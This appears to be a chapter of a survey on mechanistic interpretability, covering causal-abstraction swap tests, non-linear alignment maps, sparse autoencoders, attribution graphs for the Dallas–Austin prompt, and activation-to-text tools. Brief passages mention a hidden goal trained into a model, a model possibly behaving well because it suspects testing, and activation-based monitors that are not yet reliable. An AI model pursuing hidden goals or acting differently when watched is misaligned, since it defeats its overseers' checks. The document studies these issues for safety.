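DAS looks for a variable by rotating a layer's activation and swapping some of the rotated numbers between two runs. The rotation is one kind of alignment map, but the theory of causal abstraction also permits non-linear maps, provided they are invertible so that the researcher can convert the swapped numbers back into an activation. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that if any invertible function may serve as the alignment map, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it, with an IIA of 100%. The test then can't rule out any of these algorithms. The same equality network would pass as one that computed both equalities, one that computed only the left, and one that merely copied x1.

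### A map that contains the answers

Let φ be the alignment map. The researcher applies φ to the base and source activations, replaces some entries of φ(h_base) with the corresponding entries of φ(h_source), and calls the result z. The patched activation is then

h′ = φ⁻¹(z)

and later layers compute as usual from h′. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This holds for text and for digital images.
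- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every answer is within reach of every layer, meaning that some activation there would make the later layers give that answer.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on different inputs having different activations. We number the inputs, and φ maps the activation for input n to the code (n, n). Suppose (a,a,b,c) is input 5 and (d,d,e,e) is input 9. With input 5 as the base and input 9 as the source, replacing the base's first entry with the source's gives (9, 5). No input has this code, because an input's code always has two equal entries, so we can choose which activation (9, 5) stands for.

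If the hypothesis is that the first entry carries the left equality, the answer after this swap should be "false", so we let φ⁻¹ send (9, 5) to an activation from which the later layers answer "false". If the hypothesis is that the entry carries x1, the answer should be "true", so we choose an activation that leads to "true" instead. We can do this for every pair of inputs without using an activation twice. When an activation clearly produces an answer, all activations close enough to it produce the same answer, and there are uncountably many of these but only countably many codes. For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare number to keep track of the input and earlier swaps.

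In this construction, the alignment map contains a table of the algorithm's answers, so the network only has to turn a suitable activation into "true" or "false".

Real models probably come close to meeting the assumptions. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights represents different inputs differently with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The hand-built equality network does not, since the left pairs (0,0) and (1,1) give the same values of h1 and h2. No map, however flexible, could match that network's first layer to the account in which the layer carries x1, because sources with these two left pairs have identical effects while the account predicts different answers. A swap test can therefore still rule out some accounts when a network has discarded information.

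### Perfect scores for untrained models

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map on the equality network. They used 1.28 million swaps to train each map and 10,000 new ones to test it. The identity map leaves the activation unchanged and assigns whole neurons to variables. The linear map rotates or reflects the activation, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a RevNet, a neural network designed so that its input can be recovered from its output.

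The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, IIA for both equalities and for the left equality alone fell sharply in the third hidden layer. With a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The apparent evidence that the network keeps the equalities in its earlier layers and has merged them by the third therefore depended on using linear maps.

The account that a layer carries a copy of x1 stayed at about 50% with all three maps, which seems to contradict the theorem. Sutter and colleagues checked whether the network had discarded x1, but in ten repetitions they never found two inputs among 1.28 million with the same activation. The RevNet was too weak, and scored at most 55% even on the swaps it had trained on, although it could fit over 99% of them when there were only 1,000. The distances between activations help explain this. In the third layer, the closest two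 inputs with the same left and right equalities were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest two that differed in at least one equality were about 0.015 apart. The network had nearly erased everything except the equalities, so a map would have needed great precision to recover the rest.

So a test with a map of limited power did rule out a false hypothesis in this case. But a researcher who saw only the 50% score could not tell whether the hypothesis was false or the map was too weak, and a strong enough map would have removed the difference.

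More worryingly, an untrained equality network with random weights reached an IIA of over 80% for both equalities when Sutter and colleagues used their most complex map. Always giving the same answer would score about 50%.

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in language models on the IOI task. The hypothesised algorithm has a single variable for whether a sentence follows the pattern "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". The algorithm then outputs the name that does not repeat. Of the Pythia models they tested, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps achieved perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. The maps also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that accuracy was lower there because activations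 in these small models become so similar late in training that the map cannot easily separate them.

A model can pass a test of how it solves a task even when it cannot solve the task, because the map affects only runs with a swap. Without a swap, applying φ and then φ⁻¹ returns the original activation, so the model's wrong answers stay wrong. A swap can create a combination that no ordinary input produces, and the map can send this combination to an activation that produces the right answer. Researchers should therefore report ordinary accuracy next to IIA. Ordinary accuracy would have shown that the untrained models and the two small ones could not solve the task, but it does not reveal when a model solves the task by a different method from the one in the hypothesis.

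The complexity of the map is more informative than the score. The largest Pythia model began to succeed at the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet achieved near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. A four-layer RevNet did the same except for a dip around step 1,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Training evidently allows simpler maps to find the variable. Comparing maps by complexity resembles using code length to distinguish two probes with equal accuracy, and it has the same drawback, since nobody knows how simple a map must be before its success counts as evidence about the network.

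### Linear encoding as an assumption

Like a powerful probe, a powerful alignment map can compute a variable that the network has not computed. It can compute whether x1 = x2 from the source's activation, compute the rest of the answer from the base, and output an activation that produces the result.

Allowing only linear maps assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, but how the network encodes information is part of what the researcher wants to discover. Linear maps may reject a true hypothesis because the code is non-linear, while sufficiently flexible maps accept false ones. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. For example, the fall in IIA in the equality network's third layer could mean that the network no longer holds the two equalities separately there, or that it holds them in a form that no rotation can separate. The RevNet's success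 does not show which is true, because the layer still contains enough information about the input for a flexible map to succeed in either case.

Many researchers knowingly accept the linearity assumption. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, use only linear maps because a successful match with a non-linear map is weaker evidence. Linear maps also let them compare the size of an edit with the changes that natural swaps produce.

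The linearity assumption is also weaker than it sounds, because a linear alignment map only requires the variable to have its own subspace. The variable can be encoded in any form within that subspace. For example, suppose a network stores x1 − x2 for two bits. A linear probe cannot read equality from this number, because equal bits give 0 and unequal bits give 1 or −1, but swapping the number between runs still transfers the equality correctly.

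Linear maps can handle some well-known examples of "non-linear" representations. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A circle lies in a plane, so swapping in another input's values along two directions moves the model from one point on the circle to another. Feucht and colleagues combined circles and linear subspaces in this way in their work on addition in Llama. Sutter and colleagues also cite a study in which non-linear probes decoded the grammatical structure of sentences better than linear ones. That result concerns how easily a probe can read the information, not whether a linear swap would change the model's behaviour correctly.

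A real counterexample requires two variables that no choice of directions can separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe one from 2024. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, to repeat sequences. The networks represented each symbol with a direction and each position with a different order of magnitude. As a simplified example, suppose the first symbol has size 1 and the second size 10. If v is the direction for a and w the direction for b, the network stores "a, b" as v + 10w and "a, a" as 11v. The direction v carries information about both positions, so no subspace carries the first symbol alone.

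Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable with such a code in a pretrained large language model. They list studies that used linear maps for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, grammar and several other tasks. These studies are good evidence that the linear assumption often works, but weak evidence that it always holds, since they looked only for linear structure and would have missed anything else. Researchers can also mistake linear structure for non-linear structure. The Othello model's representation of the board looked non-linear until researchers chose better labels.

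On the IOI task, Sutter and colleagues found that the linear map's score followed the model's accuracy through training much more closely than the RevNet's did. This suggests that the linear map is the better tool, but they concede that they cannot support this intuition with an argument. The linear map sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, so it too may have been learning part of the task.

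### Testing the map on new inputs

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since it needs an entry for every possible pair of inputs.

Sutter and colleagues tested this by training and testing the maps on different names in the IOI task. Earlier test sentences had been new but reused names from the training set. With new names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well. Most of the earlier success on the untrained model therefore seems to have come from memorising names.

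Testing on new inputs does not always reveal when the map, rather than the network, is computing the answer. Each symbol in the equality task is a list of random numbers, so the 10,000 test swaps almost certainly contained no symbol from training. The untrained equality network still scored over 80% on them. A map that has learned the simple rule for comparing two lists of numbers can apply it to any symbols. Control tasks for probes have the same weakness.

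Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example that makes the point without any training at all. Imagine a circuit that works out two values directly from the four symbols: the left equality and the final answer. Its output is a copy of the final answer, so it never uses the left equality. Now recode the two stored values by keeping the left equality and defining

right equality = (left equality = final answer)

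This recoding is invertible and gives the correct right equality on every input. Suppose a researcher changes the left equality in the recoded variables, leaves the right equality alone and converts the result back. Writing 1 for "match" or "true" and 0 for the opposite, the stored values change like this:

| Left pair | Right pair | Stored (left equality, final answer) | After changing the left equality | New output |
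|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | (1,1) | (0,0) | false |
| Match | No match | (1,0) | (0,1) | true |
| No match | Match | (0,0) | (1,1) | true |
| No match | No match | (0,1) | (1,0) | false |

Every output matches that of an algorithm that stores both equalities and then compares them. But the recoding makes that comparison, by rewriting the stored answer whenever the left equality changes, and the circuit never makes it after storing its values. This map is tiny and works for all inputs, so neither a modest limit on its complexity nor a test on new symbols would reveal the problem. Swapping the stored left equality without the recoding would reveal it, because that swap has no effect on the output.

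Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that this circuit implements, in a minimal sense, the algorithm with both equalities. They compare the theorem to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) that, on a loose enough standard, almost any physical system implements any program. One common reply was to require the system's parts to have the right causal relations to each other. The theorem shows that this is not enough if the map is unrestricted. But Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that even a contrived map provides real control, since someone who has it can change one variable, keep the others fixed and obtain the predicted answer.

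Geiger, Harding and Icard think such a match may still be a poor explanation, because we usually also want to know what a system will do with unfamiliar inputs or after more training. Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child judges each pair separately and then compares the judgements, they should handle pairs of arrows straight away. This prediction depends on the new symbols entering the same procedure as the old ones, which is unlikely if the "variables" exist only under a map that has little to do with how the system works. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this partly justifies the preference for linear maps, and they cite work in which variables located by linear maps helped to predict a model's answers on altered versions of a task. They expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and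 the task.

They also find it somewhat reassuring that the maps guaranteed by the theorem were hard to learn. That was true for the copy of x1, but the RevNets learned the other maps well, even on untrained models. Their argument about prediction is stronger, because it gives researchers a way to choose between maps without settling how networks encode information in general. Researchers do, however, have to find inputs for which the rival accounts make different predictions.

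### Linear maps that link unrelated directions

Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove false positives either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with an algorithm that is clearly wrong for English. It chooses the verb by the subject's gender, so "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are".

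Suppose a language model's activation contains two numbers, g and n. The first is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and later layers ignore it. The second is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and a positive value makes the model choose "are". The base sentence about the man gives (−2,−1) and the source sentence about the woman gives (2,−1). Patching along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2) adds (2,2) to the base activation:

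(−2,−1) + (2,2) = (0,1)

Since n is now positive, the model outputs "are", as the false algorithm predicts. The patch uses a difference in gender to change grammatical number, although the model itself never connects the two.

*Parasite Features* takes its name from combinations like this one, which pair a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They resemble the signal through a dormant neuron that Makelov and colleagues described, but here the steering direction is active in ordinary runs, and the two directions concern different properties. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, DAS found such combinations in trained models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the example above, a rotation can move n by at most half the difference in g, so the combination works only because g varies more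 than n. A linear map that can also stretch the axes does not have this limit.

A researcher can easily reject the algorithm in the gender example by checking it against the model's ordinary answers, because the unpatched model writes "is" after "the woman", contrary to the algorithm. When a false algorithm gives the same ordinary answers as the model, the researcher would need separate evidence that the two directions work together in normal runs. *Parasite Features* concludes that a high IIA is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, even with linear maps.

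### Counting the explanations of one small network

Besides a false explanation passing a test, many explanations may pass at once. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment maps between a given algorithm and network are not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not reveal where the network represents each variable.

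In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured the extent of the problem by exhaustive search. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the XOR of two bits, then looked for explanations in two ways.

They ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and kept the 85 that always answered correctly. For each of these, they listed every way to describe its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the recorded activations. This produced 45,543 descriptions, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

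One study took two formulas for XOR and searched a network for groups of neurons that could carry their intermediate values. The search found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, after discarding any that a broader mapping already covered. Both formulas had perfect mappings, so swapping activations could not determine which formula the network used, or where.

The explanations disagree less than these totals suggest. For one circuit in a similar network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 descriptions. Working through the four possible inputs shows that these fall into six groups of four. The descriptions in a group agree on every neuron's value for every input, and differ only in what a gate would do with a combination that never occurs. Swaps can create some of those combinations, so an interchange test could rule out some of the descriptions.

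Some of the differences between the six groups also arise because the method that Méloux and colleagues use allows only two values per variable. The thresholds they report imply that each neuron in the first hidden layer has three levels of activity, depending on whether neither, one or both of the bits are 1. The method must therefore group the middle level with one of the other two. Grouping it with the "neither" level makes the neuron a detector for "not both", and grouping it with the "both" level makes it a detector for "neither". A variable with three values, the number of 1s in the input, would include both descriptions.

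Some of the 85 circuits may also be compatible with one another. If a circuit works alone, adding a neuron with little effect produces another circuit that works. A network with two usable copies of a variable can contain two working circuits, both real. Running a circuit alone shows that it is sufficient for the task, but not that the full network relies on it.

Even so, much ambiguity probably remains, and it grows quickly with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that included most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit description.

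Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This suggests that spare capacity causes some of the ambiguity, so the counts may not carry over to language models, which have many more neurons but also many more tasks. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its final part. But that part had only three neurons per hidden layer, so the result is little evidence of how the ambiguity changes with scale.

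### Whether one explanation is needed

Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether researchers need this assumption. Someone with a practical aim could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. They apply this view to the dispute over misleading subspaces, where a direction found by DAS may misdescribe how the network usually reaches an answer but still be useful for changing that answer.

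Several explanations can also be true together if they differ in level of detail, like the account with one equality and the account with both. Méloux and colleagues exclude such cases by counting two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or different places in the network. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same observations.

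That comparison supports accepting rival explanations only if they agree on every possible test. Explanations that have passed the same swaps may still differ on other swaps, on unusual inputs or after further training. A company that wants to remove a dangerous behaviour by editing one place in a model also needs to know whether a second copy elsewhere will keep the behaviour going.

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to a single explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any component out. They also recommend testing an explanation in several independent ways. These standards would remove some candidates, but they accept that more than one may remain.

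## Tools that propose the variables themselves

Every test described so far begins with a variable that someone has already named, so a variable that nobody thinks of goes untested. The researchers who first probed the Othello model looked for black and white discs, and their probes' scores did not show that "mine" and "yours" described the discs better. Sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and models that turn activations into text instead produce candidate variables, and the researcher then has to find out which ones the network uses. The question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas is a good example for these tools because the suspected middle step, "Texas", appears in neither the question nor the answer.

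### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to describe another network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. For an activation h, it computes

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D, a list of numbers of length 1, is the direction which that feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. There are usually many more features than neurons, sometimes millions. Training minimises

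L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

averaged over a large collection of activations. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, so most of them are zero on any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k strongest features. The formula contains no labels and does not depend on the network's answers.

The features come without labels. To label one, a researcher collects the passages that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write the labels, and introduces five ways to score them. In a common kind of test, a second language model is given the label and some new passages, and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature.

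In the hand-built equality network, such a list can miss the variable of interest. With symbols of 0 or 1, the left pair produces the activation (0,0) if the symbols match and (1,0) or (0,1) if they don't. Two features, one for "x1 is larger" and one for "x2 is larger", reconstruct all of these perfectly. A single feature for "the symbols differ" would add the same direction in both cases, so it could not reproduce both (1,0) and (0,1). Unless λ is large, training will therefore favour the two separate features. The list will then omit the left equality, which the later layers use, and someone has to notice that the two features together determine it.

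### The graph for Dallas

An SAE describes one activation at a time and does not show how one feature leads to another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) connected features into graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. Their method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, starts by building a replacement model in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP layers. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reproducing the input. "Cross-layer" means that a feature in one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

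Making an attribution graph for a prompt then takes four steps:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others.
2. Run the replacement model with those patterns held fixed. Wherever its activations differ from the original's, add the difference back as an "error node".
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output, and remove the weak ones.
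4. Label the remaining features from the texts that activate them, and group those with related meanings and similar roles.

The last step is slow. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* quotes an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced analyst.

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so it contains both the two-step method and a shortcut.

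Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting each feature in it to a negative multiple of its usual strength. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the group for naming a capital made the model answer with something other than a capital.

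For the most specific test, they made a second graph, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" in the prompt, and found the features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with places that aren't US states required larger edits in some cases.

This is close to an interchange test of a variable that the tool proposed. "Sacramento" is the answer the two-step account predicts, and random damage would be very unlikely to produce it. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects. The result is therefore good evidence that later layers can use the state to choose the capital.

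The California edits do not show how much the direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin contributes, because a strong enough push towards California could override it. To measure the shortcut, a researcher could replace the Dallas features with the Oakland ones while holding the Texas features at their usual strength. If the model relied only on the two-step route, the preference for "Austin" would not change. The California edits also set features to negative strengths, which never occur in ordinary runs, so they carry the usual risk of artificial patches.

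### What the replacement model leaves uncertain

Nobody can interpret the error nodes. If much of the influence on "Austin" passes through them, the graph is missing part of the computation, which could include a second copy of "Texas" or a stronger shortcut. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the final position, but not why the attention heads moved it there.

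The replacement model may also produce the right output through steps that the original model never takes. The suppression tests can only partly detect this. Each edit holds activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which are not guaranteed to agree. They also report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas prompt is one of the successes, so it does not show how often language models take the middle step.

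A model that has stored both facts could still fail to combine them. A transformer passes through its layers once for each token it produces, so if it identifies Texas too late, no layers that can retrieve the capital remain. In many of Lindsey and colleagues' graphs, the earlier words had active features only in early layers, while the last position had them throughout. This suggests that the model often gathers information from earlier words in its first layers and does most of the remaining computation at the end of the prompt.

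To find the layer at which "Texas" appears, a researcher could use a lens, a fixed linear map that translates each layer's activation into a ranking of words. The Jacobian lens bases this map on how small changes to a layer's activation affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) improved this lens by grouping similar activations, fitting a map to each group and learning which groups to discard. In their tests, the resulting J++ lens revealed intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the Jacobian lens.

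A lens has the same limits as a probe, and a swap would give better evidence about timing. If replacing Texas with California at the last position changes the answer at every layer up to the twentieth but at no later layer, the model has probably used the state by then.

### Why a feature is not yet a tested variable

Researchers usually label a feature from the passages that activate it most strongly, but the feature may mean something else when it activates at ordinary strengths. A label can also be too specific. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to texts about law and government in Texas, a subject that has little to do with the feature's role in finding the capital.

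Labels also tend to describe when a feature is active, not what it does. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature late in the model that is typically active just before the word "Austin" but makes that word less likely. Someone who saw only the examples that activate it would label it "say Austin" and expect the opposite effect. A May 2026 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour, so the description should include those connections too.

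*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists other known problems with autoencoders. Several features may duplicate each other, one concept may split into many narrower features, and retraining from different random weights may give a different set of features. In feature absorption, a general feature does not activate where it should because a more specific feature activates instead.

Training encourages absorption because it penalises the total strength of active features, which can be lower with one combined feature than with two separate ones. Suppose the activation for every US state contains a direction s, and the activation for Texas also contains a direction t, where s and t have length 1 and are at right angles. Describing Texas with separate features for s and t takes a total strength of 2. A single feature that points along s + t reconstructs the activation equally well with a strength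 of only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the "US state" feature stays at zero for Texas. A researcher who checked only that feature would wrongly conclude that the model does not represent Texas as a state.

The reconstruction can also leave out the variable. Its error depends on how much of the activation is missing, not on how much the missing part affects later layers. If the signal for "Texas" accounts for 1% of the variation in an activation, an autoencoder that captures 90% of the variation may still omit it.

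Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with reconstructions from the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This drop was hard to see from common scores. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, the model with reconstructions has a loss of 2.4, and replacing the activations with zeros gives a loss of 10. The autoencoder then "recovers" 95% of the loss, although an increase from 2 to 2.4 is large for a language model.

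### SAEs, DAS and plain neurons

If a proposed feature carries a variable, swapping it between runs should change the model's answer as the hypothesised algorithm predicts. One of the two tracks in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses this test to compare methods for finding the part of an activation that carries a given variable. The source inputs are the same for every method.

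The benchmark's four tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Their datasets range in size from 260 multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects to about 75,000 arithmetic problems. For indirect object identification, a private test set uses names and objects absent from the public data, so a method can't succeed by memorising them. The models also had to be able to do the task. Llama-3.1-8B answered 92% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-2 small answered only 6% correctly, so there would be little point in looking for the variables behind GPT-2 small's answers.

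DAS performed best, which is not surprising because it learns its directions from examples of the swaps it should explain. SAE features did no better than plain neurons. That result is more damaging to SAEs than the gap with DAS, because the main reason for training an SAE is to obtain better units than neurons. But a poor score can come from the choice of features, the autoencoder's errors or a variable that is spread over many features, and it doesn't show that SAEs are useless for suggesting hypotheses.

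Plain neurons may also be better than researchers had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata found that 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons in newer image models were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the older model that had shaped the field's views. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes a related Goodfire post on language models, which reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised one kind of model's loss by only 2.9%. These findings would help explain the benchmark result, but a neuron can be easy to label without carrying the variable in a particular hypothesis, such as h1 in the hand-built equality network.

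### Turning activations into text

Some tools generate a new description for each activation instead of using feature labels fixed in advance. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers call such a model an activation oracle. Training one requires activations for which someone already knows the right answers.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids that requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first, V, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second, R, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

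‖h − R(z)‖²

by rewarding V for descriptions from which R can reconstruct h. Before this stage, both copies practise on ordinary summaries of the text that led up to each activation, because without such practice V writes nonsense. The finished NLAs captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

A description can contain false statements even when it produces a good reconstruction. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that claims were more often true if they recurred at several positions. But they could check only claims about the text. A claim that the model is "thinking of Texas" is about the model, so it can't be checked against the text.

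### Read from the activation or guessed

If an NLA's description of the last activation in the Dallas prompt mentions Texas, the model may have worked out the state. But the activation may instead encode only "Dallas" and "capital of the state", and V, which is itself a capable language model, may have inferred Texas. Powerful probes raise the same problem, and V is far more powerful than they are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that V is less able to draw new conclusions because it receives a single activation and not the whole text. That may hold for long chains of reasoning, but getting from Dallas to Texas takes only one well-known fact.

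Activation oracles can also take hints from the question. An oracle asked "Which state is the model considering?" can give a plausible answer without using the activation much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording the question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle why a model had answered as it did about bypassing an electronic lock, the oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

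Several checks can help to separate reading from guessing:

- Give the same reader the prompt but no activation. If it mentions Texas just as often, its description of the activation adds little evidence.
- Give it an activation in which the Dallas features are unchanged but California has replaced Texas. A reader that still reports Texas is probably inferring the state from the city.
- Delete the claim from the description and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims did more damage on average, but individual results were noisy. In the Dallas case, R might also infer Texas from the remaining mention of Dallas, so a true claim could appear to be unnecessary.
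- Edit the claim, reconstruct an activation from each version of the description, and add the difference to the model's own activation. The model's answer should change accordingly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the last check on a poem whose second line Claude Opus 4.6 would normally end with "rabbit". They changed rabbits to mice in the description, and the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Because the edited description contained those words, the edit might have made them more likely regardless of what the model had planned.

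Their second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked the model for an odd number, but the prompt included a note that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random edit of the same kind. Because the edit did not specify a new answer, the result is better evidence that the description had captured something the model used.

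People may also be able to guess a tool's discoveries from the model's behaviour alone. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, took four findings from the NLA study, described the behaviour in each without its cause, and prompted two older language models for explanations. For every finding, the reported cause was among a model's first three suggestions in at least six out of ten attempts. A plausible and correct description is therefore weak evidence that the tool has revealed anything new, although this result doesn't mean that the NLA's descriptions were guesses.

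### Predicting the effects of prompt edits

Karvonen and colleagues then tested on a large scale whether such tools help to explain behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, looks for surprising responses to real users' prompts and edits the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the results of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the inputs to a and b, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused the mistake.

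The experiments became a prediction task in which an AI agent read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The task included only clear cases, where the measured change was either at least 50 points (a true claim) or at most 15 (a false one). Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times.

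None of the tools helped agents tell true claims from false ones. Each agent's score was the chance that it would rate a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, access to a tool changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and every change was compatible with zero. Results were similar for a second target model and for agents based on three companies' models. Having another AI model search overnight for better instructions made no difference either.

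The agents did use the tools' output. In the randomNum case, the NLA's description mentioned a random number "between min and max", which pointed to the right cause. But other descriptions were misleading or missed the cause, and these cancelled out the gains. The descriptions usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see in the conversation, but an explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only 0.6% of the true claims.

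This is strong evidence against treating such descriptions as causal explanations, but less direct evidence about hidden intermediate steps. Every cause in CHIVE was in the prompt, whereas "Texas" is not in the Dallas prompt. The same kinds of tools have done better when the important concept was missing from the text. In the NLA study, for instance, agents with an NLA could discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. CHIVE also excluded activation patching, because changing the model's activations would come too close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. It therefore tested what agents could learn by reading activations, but not what they could learn by following up a description with a swap.

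Anthropic uses these tools to assess its models before release. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post that accompanies the CHIVE paper, notes that most of the published assessments do not compare the tools' findings with what someone could learn from the conversation alone. It recommends treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive. It adds that the behaviour in CHIVE was mostly simple, and that the tools may be more useful when no clean edit to the prompt could test an explanation, such as when a model may have behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

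Laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to more practical problems by late 2025. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026, towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers have more need to inspect activations directly. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

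## Random networks, planted algorithms and error rates

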